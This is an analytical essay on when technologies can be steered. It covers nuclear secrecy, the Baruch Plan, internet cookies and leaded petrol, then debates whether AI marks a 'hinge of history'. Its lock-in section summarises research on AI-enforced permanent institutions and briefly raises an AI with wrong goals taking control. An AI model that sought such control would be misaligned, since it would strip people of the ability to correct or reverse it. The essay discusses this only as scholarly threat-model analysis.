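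The Australian government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair, because a law that many people break can still do some good. The surveys also tested the hardest part of the task, removing children who already have accounts and friends online. A child who was eight when the ban began may never join, but nobody will know for several years. However, the regulator's survey is part of a two-year study, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026), so Australia will get some feedback soon and can tighten the age checks or drop the ban.

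### Which claims about the early internet survive?

Of the many claims that the early internet was steerable, the best supported is that a few people could once change the core protocols far more easily than anyone can now. This does not mean they could have built a safer internet, because they had little usable cryptography, did not expect so many hostile users, and worked for a government that wanted to keep encryption weak.

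The claim about Section 230 is only partly right. Congress and the courts had a real choice between 1995 and 1997, but they could foresee its effects only on message boards, not on the platforms that came later. Privatisation was also a real choice, though the alternative probably would not have done much about tracking or harmful content.

Third-party cookies are the strongest example of a missed chance to steer the internet. People knew about the harm, had an inexpensive remedy and would have faced much less opposition than they did twenty years later. But the engineers who wrote the standard, much like the scientists who opposed leaded petrol in the 1920s, could not make companies act on their advice. Netscape and Microsoft were free to ignore the standard.

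The internet can still be changed, though some changes are harder than they were when it was young. Most web traffic became encrypted when the web was more than twenty years old, which needed free certificates and a few large companies with no reason to object. Limiting the use of personal data for advertising is harder now than in 1997 because it means taking revenue from companies that have far more to lose than they did then.

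## Could people at the time have recognised the moment?

People might have steered some features of nuclear power, GM crops and the internet, but those features became hard to change at very different times, often before anyone knew what was wrong with them.

| Feature | When it was easiest to change | When people knew of the harm | Who could decide | Did it change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of power reactor | Early 1950s to 1963 | Still disputed | US Navy, Euratom, two manufacturers | Hardly; a few rivals survive |
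| Number of American reactors | 1963 to about 1968 | Early 1970s, as costs rose | Utilities, Atomic Energy Commission | Yes; utilities cancelled more than half their orders |
| Patents on GM plants | 1974 to 1980 | 1990s, when farmers could not replant seed | Stanford, Supreme Court, Congress | Only for natural genes |
| GM crops in European fields | 1996 to 1999 | Still disputed | Supermarkets, governments | Yes; they nearly vanished |
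| The internet's core protocol | Until 1983 | By 1992, when addresses were running short | ARPA | About half, over thirty years |
| Third-party cookies | 1994 to 1997 | 1997 | Netscape and Microsoft | In some browsers |
| Unencrypted web traffic | After 2013 | 1990s; its scale in 2013 | Browser makers, websites | Yes, within about five years |

Cookies and web encryption are the only cases in which people clearly knew about the harm while the feature was easy to change. The second column also relies on hindsight. At the time, people could often tell that a decision was coming, as with the Supreme Court's patent case, but not how much would depend on it, as with the Navy's choice of a submarine reactor.

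A few people nevertheless said at the time that the moment had come. Two of the best-documented attempts to act on that belief concern the atomic bomb.

### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England from the Nazis, realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. If a neutron split a nucleus and released two more neutrons, each of those could do the same. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries should share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he expected to fail because action would seem "premature" to many people "until it will be too late". Collingridge described the same dilemma 45 years later. Britain's leading physicists thought Szilárd's chain reaction was unworkable,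 and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, heard that scientists in Germany had split uranium. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilárd, as he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, by assuming that it would happen.

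Szilárd also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, to say that he might later cable a request for secrecy. Two days afterwards Fermi wrote to Joliot about other matters and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. They had not yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which mattered because a chain reaction needs more than one.

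That same month, Szilárd's and Fermi's groups estimated the number at about two. German troops also occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the Columbia papers because his colleagues wanted to. Within three weeks, Szilárd and his friends had won over leading British physicists, Niels Bohr, a competing group in Washington and the editor of the main American physics journal.

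Joliot refused because he believed in open science and needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, two refugees were promoting. A press report had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had already announced the French result. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

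Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success", and that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, gives a reason to doubt that success would have lasted. Within about a week of learning about fission, Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently thought of a chain reaction, so a pact could have hidden measurements but not the idea. It also needed every group to comply. If six groups each had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would was 0.9⁶, or 53%, and with ten groups it would have been 35%.

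The more valuable secret came a year later, in spring 1940, when Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator for a reactor. Szilárd asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilárd's side. German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it would not work and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By summer 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before publication, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones.

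MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises an investigation by Katja Grace, concludes that Szilárd's efforts could probably have been expected to slow the German project, but may have made little difference in the end because that project fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilárd judged the importance of the subject much better than its timing. He called for secrecy nearly four years before anyone discovered fission, and his best opportunity came after his campaign seemed to have failed. Someone who had treated April 1939 as the last chance would have given up before the carbon measurement. An outsider could not easily have known whether to believe Szilárd or Fermi, who was the more eminent physicist and had seen the same evidence.

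### The Baruch Plan

By 1946 the importance of nuclear weapons was obvious. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had very few. Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that in the same year two senior American science officials advised that other countries could catch up within four years. That was a good forecast, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

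On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. "Now, if ever, is the time to act for the common good," he said, according to Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and license the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

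Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would remain. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds that neither side was inclined to change its position over the next six months. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. This effectively ended the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

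Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Whichever country revealed its secrets or disarmed first would be exposed if the other backed out. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb. Meanwhile, the United States was sending its soldiers home and relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

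Better diplomacy might have helped a little. Baruch had toughened an earlier American plan, written largely by Oppenheimer, by adding sanctions and removing the veto. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, reports that Oppenheimer called the result "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the earlier version. But in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which he approved adding inspections to the Soviet proposal, but warns that this does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), had already dismissed Gromyko's proposal as "thoroughly disingenuous".

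An agreement might not have lasted anyway. American planners hoped to control the bomb by controlling uranium, which they believed to be rare, but by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more abundant than they had thought.

The technology was young, the arsenal was tiny and people understood the danger, yet the technology was still hard to steer towards international control. Recognising the moment was not enough, because only two governments could bring about such control and neither wanted it on terms the other would accept. The episode is also a reason for caution about speeches like Baruch's, because a negotiator who says that it is now or never may be trying to pressure the other side.

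### Junctures that end without change

The year 1946 was not necessarily a critical juncture in which people made the wrong choice. Capoccia and Kelemen explain that choices matter much more than usual in these short periods because the economic, ideological and organisational constraints on powerful people loosen. Change becomes possible but not certain, so the old arrangement may survive. Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish a juncture from a tipping point, at which slowly accumulating pressure passes a threshold. In that case the outcome has been getting steadily more likely for years, and there need not be any short period in which choices matter so much.

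One test for a near miss is whether people seriously considered an alternative and only narrowly rejected it. The secrecy pact of April 1939 passes fairly well, because only one laboratory blocked it and a letter from someone more eminent might have persuaded the scientists there. The Baruch Plan does badly because, although officials seriously considered international control, a historian can imagine it succeeding only by supposing that the American and Soviet governments had different aims. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest counterfactuals as remote as Stalin dying in 1945.

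Comparing countries can help, because what might have happened in one may have happened in another. Europe's rejection of GM crops, for example, is some evidence of what American supermarkets could have done. But such cases are not fully independent, because later decision-makers learn from earlier ones, as French officials did from American reactors.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Fermi's judgement was reasonable given what he knew, although in hindsight he looks complacent and Szilárd wise. The bomb that physicists imagined in early 1939 contained tons of natural uranium, and Weart points out that they were right to think nobody would build one for many years, if ever. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating out large amounts of the rare uranium isotope that makes a bomb practical.

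A second bias comes from studying only technologies that went wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* drew its first cases from technologies that had brought unwelcome consequences, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings*. Such a collection can show how people ignore warnings, but not how often warnings are right or how often technologies become hard to change.

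Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 technologies become hard to change and the other 80 stay easy to change. Suppose also that a few powerful companies control 60% of the technologies in each group. Someone who studies only the 20 will find that such companies control 12 of them, and may conclude that concentrated control makes technologies hard to change. But such companies also control 48 of the other 80, which is the same proportion, so in this example there is no relationship between concentrated control and how hard a technology is to change.

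### Two late changes

Any list meant to correct this bias should include leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-depleting chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Thomas Midgley helped develop both, and both were used around the world for decades before governments phased them out.

The alliance behind leaded petrol in the United States finally broke up because of a different pollution problem. To meet new limits on exhaust fumes, carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to most new cars in the 1975 model year. Lead ruins these converters, so the industry that had introduced leaded petrol now needed unleaded fuel. In 1985 and 1986 the government cut the amount of lead it allowed in leaded petrol by about 90%. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded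 petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

Governments acted faster on CFCs, agreeing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The treaty was highly corrigible, as Collingridge recommended. It initially required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but included regular scientific reviews, and governments soon tightened it to a complete phase-out. Every country has now joined, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had resisted regulation but was well placed to sell the substitutes. Some of these substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce them too.

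In both cases substitutes were available or nearly so, people could keep their cars and refrigerators, and part of the industry stood to gain from the change. Late change is much harder to imagine without those conditions. The delay also did harm, because children breathed in lead for half a century before the phase-out began. And somebody picked these cases because they ended well, so they show that late change is possible but not how common it is.

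### Five signs

The histories suggest five things that people can observe at the time, without knowing how the story ends.

- **Live alternatives.** A rival counts as live if somebody is still making or developing it. Nobody can steer toward an option that has disappeared, so a falling number suggests that a window is closing.
- **Speed of commitment relative to feedback lag.** If commitments pile up much faster than results come in, as with American reactors in the 1960s, malleability is probably falling faster than foresight is rising.
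- **Number of deciders.** The fewer there are, the more likely it is that persuading one of them will change the outcome.
- **Cost of reversal.** This is what users and producers would have to spend or give up in order to switch today.
- **Strength of organised beneficiaries.** These are the companies, agencies or professions that gain from the present course and can be expected to defend it.

They mostly indicate how easily a technology can be changed, and none measures foresight directly. The second gives a hint about whether learning is keeping up.

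In the table, a sign scores 1 if it suggested an open window, 0 if it suggested a closing or closed one, and ½ if it was mixed. Deciders score high if there were few of them, and beneficiaries score high if they were weak.

| Case | Alternatives | Speed | Deciders | Reversal | Beneficiaries | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, 1925 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | It spread |
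| Fission secrecy, April 1939 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 2½ | One group refused |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 3 | No agreement |
| Reactor type, 1955 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | Light water won |
| Number of US reactors, 1966 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 2½ | Boom, then cancellations |
| Leaded petrol, 1970 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 4 | Phased out |
| Patents on GM plants, 1980 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | Allowed, after a 5–4 ruling |
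| Core internet protocol, 1982 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Replaced on a set date |
| CFCs, 1987 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 3 | Phased out |
| Third-party cookies, 1997 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Browser makers kept them |
| GM crops in Europe, 1998 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 4½ | Nearly vanished |
| Web encryption, 2013 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Spread quickly |

These are rough judgements made knowing the outcomes, so they are open to hindsight bias, as any history is. Still, leaded petrol scores higher in 1970 than in 1925, which conflicts with the idea that technologies are easiest to steer when they are new.

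The totals are poor predictors. CFCs in 1987 have the same total as atomic weapons in 1946, and cookies have the same total as web encryption, though the outcomes in each pair differed. Adding up the signs assumes that a high score on one can make up for a low score on another, but high scores on everything else won't help if the only people who can make a change oppose it.

Each sign would also have misled somebody. There were many reactor types in 1955, but that was no use to a buyer who couldn't tell which was best. In the 1960s, reactor orders grew faster than experience with reactors, but utilities could still cancel them, so an order was less of a commitment than it looked. Having only two decision-makers did not help with cookies, while encryption spread quickly even though it involved millions of separate websites. Europe could have lifted its restrictions on GM crops at little expense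 at almost any time, but it kept them for decades. The strength of the CFC industry looked like an obstacle until its largest firm saw a market for the replacements.

### How to test the signs

A proper test would need many technologies, chosen without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could take every new technology that a set of trade journals covered in, say, 1950, 1965 and 1980, including those since forgotten. For each, they would specify a feature that people might have wanted to change. One team would then score the five signs at intervals of a few years in the technology's history, using only documents written before each date. A second team, without seeing the scores, would record every serious attempt to change that feature, how much effort went into it and whether it worked.

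If the signs are useful, attempts should succeed more often when the scores are high. Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 30% would require about 93 attempts in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. That is a lot of archival work, but not an unreasonable amount. A third team would have to judge whether the successful changes were improvements, since otherwise the study would measure malleability rather than steerability.

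A further difficulty is that campaigners tend to act when they expect to win. A high success rate in some period might mean that the technology was easy to change, or only that campaigners had waited for a good opportunity. Researchers could avoid this problem by focusing on pushes whose timing had nothing to do with the technology, such as a change of government or a court case that happened to finish in a particular year, but there may not be enough of these to fill both groups.

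## What does it mean to say that AI is at a hinge of history?

In 2011 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings, and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. In a 2015 talk he added that if nobody else in the observable universe is intelligent, this may be the critical period in the history of the universe, because people could either start a galaxy-wide civilisation or die out first.

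Parfit gave almost no argument for the hinge claim, that the present is an exceptionally influential time for the long-run future. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) describes two views that would support it. The "time of perils" view is that humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. The other view, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that somebody will soon build AI far more capable than any human, and that this AI or the people who control it will decide what happens for the rest of history.

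### Influential times and pivotal times

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good somebody can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. This is close to steerability, but for the whole future of civilisation instead of one technology. Influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential, even if they chose not to. Influence also varies between people at the same date, since a poor farmer may have no access to the opportunities that make a period influential.

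A pivotal time is one at which people could make an enormous difference, whether or not they know it. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed humanity's future but had no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer's time would be pivotal but not influential, just as reactor design in the early 1950s was malleable but not very steerable.

A later generation can therefore have more influence even if less is still undecided, as long as foresight has grown proportionally faster than malleability has fallen. Most arguments that AI is at a hinge of history are arguments that the present is pivotal. Showing that the present is influential would also require showing that people now know which direction to steer AI.

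### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's version of the hinge claim is that we are among the very most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live. Before looking at any evidence, he thinks, you should treat yourself as a random member of that population. If humanity settles 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, there could be a trillion trillion people to come, so the prior probability is

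10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. This is roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If there are only 100 trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million.

Evidence can overcome a low prior. The strength of evidence is its Bayes factor, or how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill points out that a good clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and that the case for the hinge claim consists of informal arguments about the future.

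He also finds the claim "fishy". People who deal out a shuffled pack of cards rightly believe what they see, even though any particular order is extremely unlikely. But if the cards come out in perfect order, they should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their reasoning, especially because current events are much more vivid than past or future ones. In the third century BC, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin conquered them, but its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later.

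People still make such claims. Jack Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 477* that we are evidently "in the early stages of the singularity", a period in which AI transforms the world extremely fast. Clark has much better evidence about AI than most people, but he also co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies building it.

In a 2019 blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill tried to estimate how often people would have misleading evidence that they were living at a hinge of history. The Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the world wars might all have looked like hinges to people at the time. If just one of the past hundred centuries wrongly looked like a hinge, the Bayes factor is at most about 100. MacAskill put the probability that this is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%, and called those figures made-up and unstable.

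### Does a huge future make the hinge claim unlikely?

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim differs from Parfit's. Parfit called our time a hinge because humanity might not survive it, but MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and spreads to the stars. If we knew that version to be true, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance that there will be very few.

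This changes the prior a great deal. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. For any given N, the chance of being among the most influential million is 1/N. When N is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N, written E(1/N), and not one divided by the average of N, or 1/E(N). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion is the last, and a 90% chance that a trillion trillion people follow. Then

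E(1/N) = 0.1 × 1/7,700 + 0.9 × 1/10¹⁸ ≈ 1/77,000

1/E(N) ≈ 1/(0.9 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸

The correct figure is thirteen orders of magnitude larger because the average of 1/N depends mostly on small values of N, which barely affect the average of N. A Bayes factor of about 8,600 would raise a prior of one in 77,000 to a posterior of one in ten.

Counting people who have already lived does little to save MacAskill's argument. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior chance that someone is among the million most influential people so far is at most one in 100,000. But nobody can pass resources back to the dead, and MacAskill himself believes that we have more influence than they did.

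Mogensen is right about the arithmetic and about what Parfit meant, but almost all of the one in 77,000 probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. In a March 2020 correction to his post, MacAskill explained that he was assessing the joint claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead. People who believe we live at the hinge of history must give this joint claim a substantial probability, unless they think humanity is almost certainly doomed. Mogensen's correction does not make the joint claim more probable.

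A better reason to doubt the tiny prior is that we know roughly when we live. MacAskill concedes that the present is unusual because everyone lives on one planet and the world economy is growing so fast. If it grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be confined to a short part of a long history, and we are in that part. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential century falls within these 10,000 years. Spread evenly, that gives each of the hundred centuries a 0.1% chance however many people will ever live, and 0.1% is the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range.

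MacAskill replies that rapid growth does not single out *this* century from the next few thousand years. For practical purposes, the comparison can be limited to the period to which people today can pass resources, perhaps the next thousand years. He thinks this century is unlikely to be the most influential even within that period. But if the period contains ten centuries, each starts with a one in ten chance of being the most influential, and evidence with a Bayes factor of 9 would raise that to even odds. A single decade starts with a one in 100 chance and would need a factor of 99. Both require strong evidence, but ordinary evidence can sometimes be that strong.

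### Has influence been growing?

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on priors, is that people's influence over the long-run future has grown mainly because scientific and moral knowledge has grown. Knowledge should keep growing, so future people should have more influence than we do. He thinks we should prefer an educated European in 1600 to have passed money on to us instead of trying to improve the long-run future directly. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of straw, regarded slavery as natural, and knew of almost no threat to humanity that they could have reduced. The choice is closer for someone in 1970, but scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and nobody in 1970 could have done much about AI.

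Mogensen points out that this argument makes us the most influential people so far, a kind of claim that MacAskill's first argument treats as suspicious. It is also odd for influence to increase over time, since people affect those who come after them but not those who came before. MacAskill avoids this oddity only by not counting investment as influence. If someone in 1600 did good by improving the abilities, opportunities and aims of people today, he might count that as investment.

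But MacAskill does not say clearly where spending ends and investing begins. He classes using one's time to recruit more altruists as investment, yet seems to class changing society's values, for example through a religious institution, as direct spending. It is unclear how he would class spending money on recruiting altruists, or helping existing altruists gain power. Mogensen considers defining an investment as anything done for a distant outcome. But MacAskill is writing for longtermists, who think that effects on the far future matter most, and this definition would make almost everything they do an investment, leaving no question of whether to spend or invest.

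It is also unclear whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that expected good depends on our own probabilities, but he counts past people's ignorance against them. To fix this, Mogensen suggests imagining past people trying to do the most good by their own beliefs, then judging their choices by ours. Even so, a rise in the value of spending would not be a reason to save. Suppose that spending a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1900 and 20 today, and that investing it did as much good at each date. The value of spending would have risen twentyfold, but people today would have no reason to prefer investing.

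These replies do not settle whether the hinge claim is true, and Mogensen does not argue that it is. MacAskill's premise that knowledge has grown is hard to dispute, and from it he projects a trend in foresight. He says much less about how malleable the future will be. If AI is about to determine how the future goes, our descendants may understand the choice far better than we do but be unable to change it.

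### How AI could fix long-run outcomes

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how this could happen. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It defines a feature of the future as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was very uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Human extinction would count, and so would the rule of someone who could change course at any moment but will never want to. As the second example shows, this kind of lock-in differs from lock-in to a keyboard or a reactor because it can occur even when change would be easy.

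Regimes have usually ended because other countries invaded, leaders died, new technologies spread new values, or their own soldiers turned on them. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes.

An institution would start by preserving its goals. It could store an AI mind that understands the founders' intentions and could answer questions they never considered when writing a constitution. Keeping several copies would protect the AI mind from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong result about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among nine does so about once in 80 million.

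The institution would then use AI to carry out its goals, replacing the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel. These systems would have to keep learning, and their values might drift as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could restart an unused copy of the original system for each important decision, brief it on the situation and let it judge.

Finally, an institution that already dominated the world could prevent disruption by watching potential rivals and storing copies of itself in many places, eventually on other planets. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

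They argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are least sure of the second step, since nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals one wants, and voting among copies cannot correct a mistake that every copy shares. Even if that step failed, an AI with the wrong goals might take control and lock in an outcome itself. Removing only one cause of instability may achieve little. They cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing.

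Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admits in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy". All of this reasoning is about machines that nobody has built, but it is more specific than Parfit's remark because critics can dispute it one step at a time.

### MacAskill's change of emphasis

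By 2025 MacAskill was himself arguing for much of the lock-in case. His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, answers the objection that almost everything people do now will "wash out" over millions of years. He argues that history's constant flux so far doesn't mean it will never settle, and compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball keeps moving until it comes to rest.

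He describes several other mechanisms besides AI-enforced institutions. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design citizens who never want to rebel. People might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their convictions. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them permanently.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, if three independent and equally important questions determined how well the future goes, settling one of them would reduce the variance by a third.

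This is a very strong claim. If this century removes a third of the variance, at most two later centuries could remove as much, because the reductions cannot add up to more than the whole. But a century can be this pivotal without being influential, since the variance could disappear through a war or a coup that no well-meaning person could have prevented, or through a choice whose consequences nobody understood.

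The decision might also come before the technology that makes it permanent. MacAskill describes a government that can probably hold power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The strategy works only if the risk of losing power falls quickly as the terms lengthen. With a constant 10% risk per term, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten terms and is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each term, the government has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

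MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, hopes that good decisions could build on one another in a similar way. A country that paused AI development for a month might realise in that time that it needed another month, and then several more. The parallel is imperfect because a ruler already wants to stay in power, whereas people who pause to think may decide they have thought enough.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill explained why he had moved away from his earlier scepticism. He had relied on long-run trends and the improbability of living at a special time, but people who reasoned in detail about particular causes had made better predictions about Covid, solar power and AI. He had tracked this only informally, and he acknowledged that expert forecasters tend not to share his new views. He also thought the evidence about AI had improved enormously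 since 2017.

His most concrete argument was that AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once. That makes the next five to ten years unusual, whatever one thinks of base rates. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid and self-reinforcing improvement in AI, will start within ten years.

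Fast progress may make a period both more pivotal and less influential. MacAskill asks people to imagine the technology of the past century arriving in a decade, while humans think no faster than before. Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. His earlier chapter warned that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. People who think AI is at a hinge therefore need to explain how anybody will learn enough in time to choose well, as well as pointing to its speed.

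### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society so abruptly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it like a separate species. A "normal" technology can still have large effects, and in his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan put AI's effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But after a powerful technology is invented, people still have to turn it into useful products and reorganise their work around them.

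Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the latest statement of this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. Medicine is their main example. Suppose, with invented figures, that discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait eight years. Kapoor and his colleagues want to find ways to speed up testing too, and criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They also want society to become more resilient to harm from AI, instead of relying mainly on making the AI itself safe.

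If they are right, people will make thousands of decisions about AI over decades, in hospitals, courts and schools, and will see the results of many of them before making the next ones. Influence would be spread out, and people would have time to improve their foresight. Narayanan thinks the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Kapoor and colleagues say they take this possibility seriously and plan to measure progress towards it.

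One reply is that AI will improve faster than organisations can adopt it. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than four years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge work to being smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before organisations have finished adopting human-level AI. This would make slow adoption less reassuring, but superhuman AI would still need data from patients and permission to treat them.

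theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a blog post, argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI will be able to do everything a human can, and do it better. That may decide how many jobs remain for people. It does not decide how quickly things change, because Kapoor and his colleagues could accept that AI will match every human ability and still expect it to wait for regulators. Other critics reject the label from the opposite direction. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, objects to the rhetoric of calling AI normal in the first place.

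The diffusion argument is weaker against lock-in than against predictions about jobs or medicine. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's mechanism requires control of armies, police forces and the most capable AI, which could depend on a few governments and companies rather than on millions of firms reorganising. Hospitals might take thirty years to adopt AI while one government automates its army in five. People could then infer little from slow adoption elsewhere about how long they had to prevent a permanent concentration of power.

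AI could have moments when it is easier to steer even if the hinge claim is false. Nuclear power and the internet were normal technologies in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, yet a few people made choices about reactors, protocols and cookies that others later found hard to undo. Someone who expects AI to spread as slowly as electricity did could consistently think that this year is a particularly good time to influence who owns the data centres or how schools use chatbots.

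## Can the claim about AI be tested?

Nobody alive today will find out whether this is the most influential time ever, because the answer depends on every century still to come and on effects that may take thousands of years to appear. Events in the next few decades could make the claim look less likely but could not confirm it. For example, it would look less likely if people in 2060 understood AI far better than we do and could change its course just as easily. Until there is evidence of that kind, much of the argument will be about how improbable the claim was to begin with.

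"AI is easier to steer now than it will be in ten years" is a smaller claim, and people can check it if they say which feature of AI they mean and who would change it. For example, it may be easier now than in 2036 for Congress to require outside testing of new models, but no easier for a town to refuse a data centre. Someone who makes the claim about Congress predicts that by 2036 a testing law will be harder to pass or will do less good.

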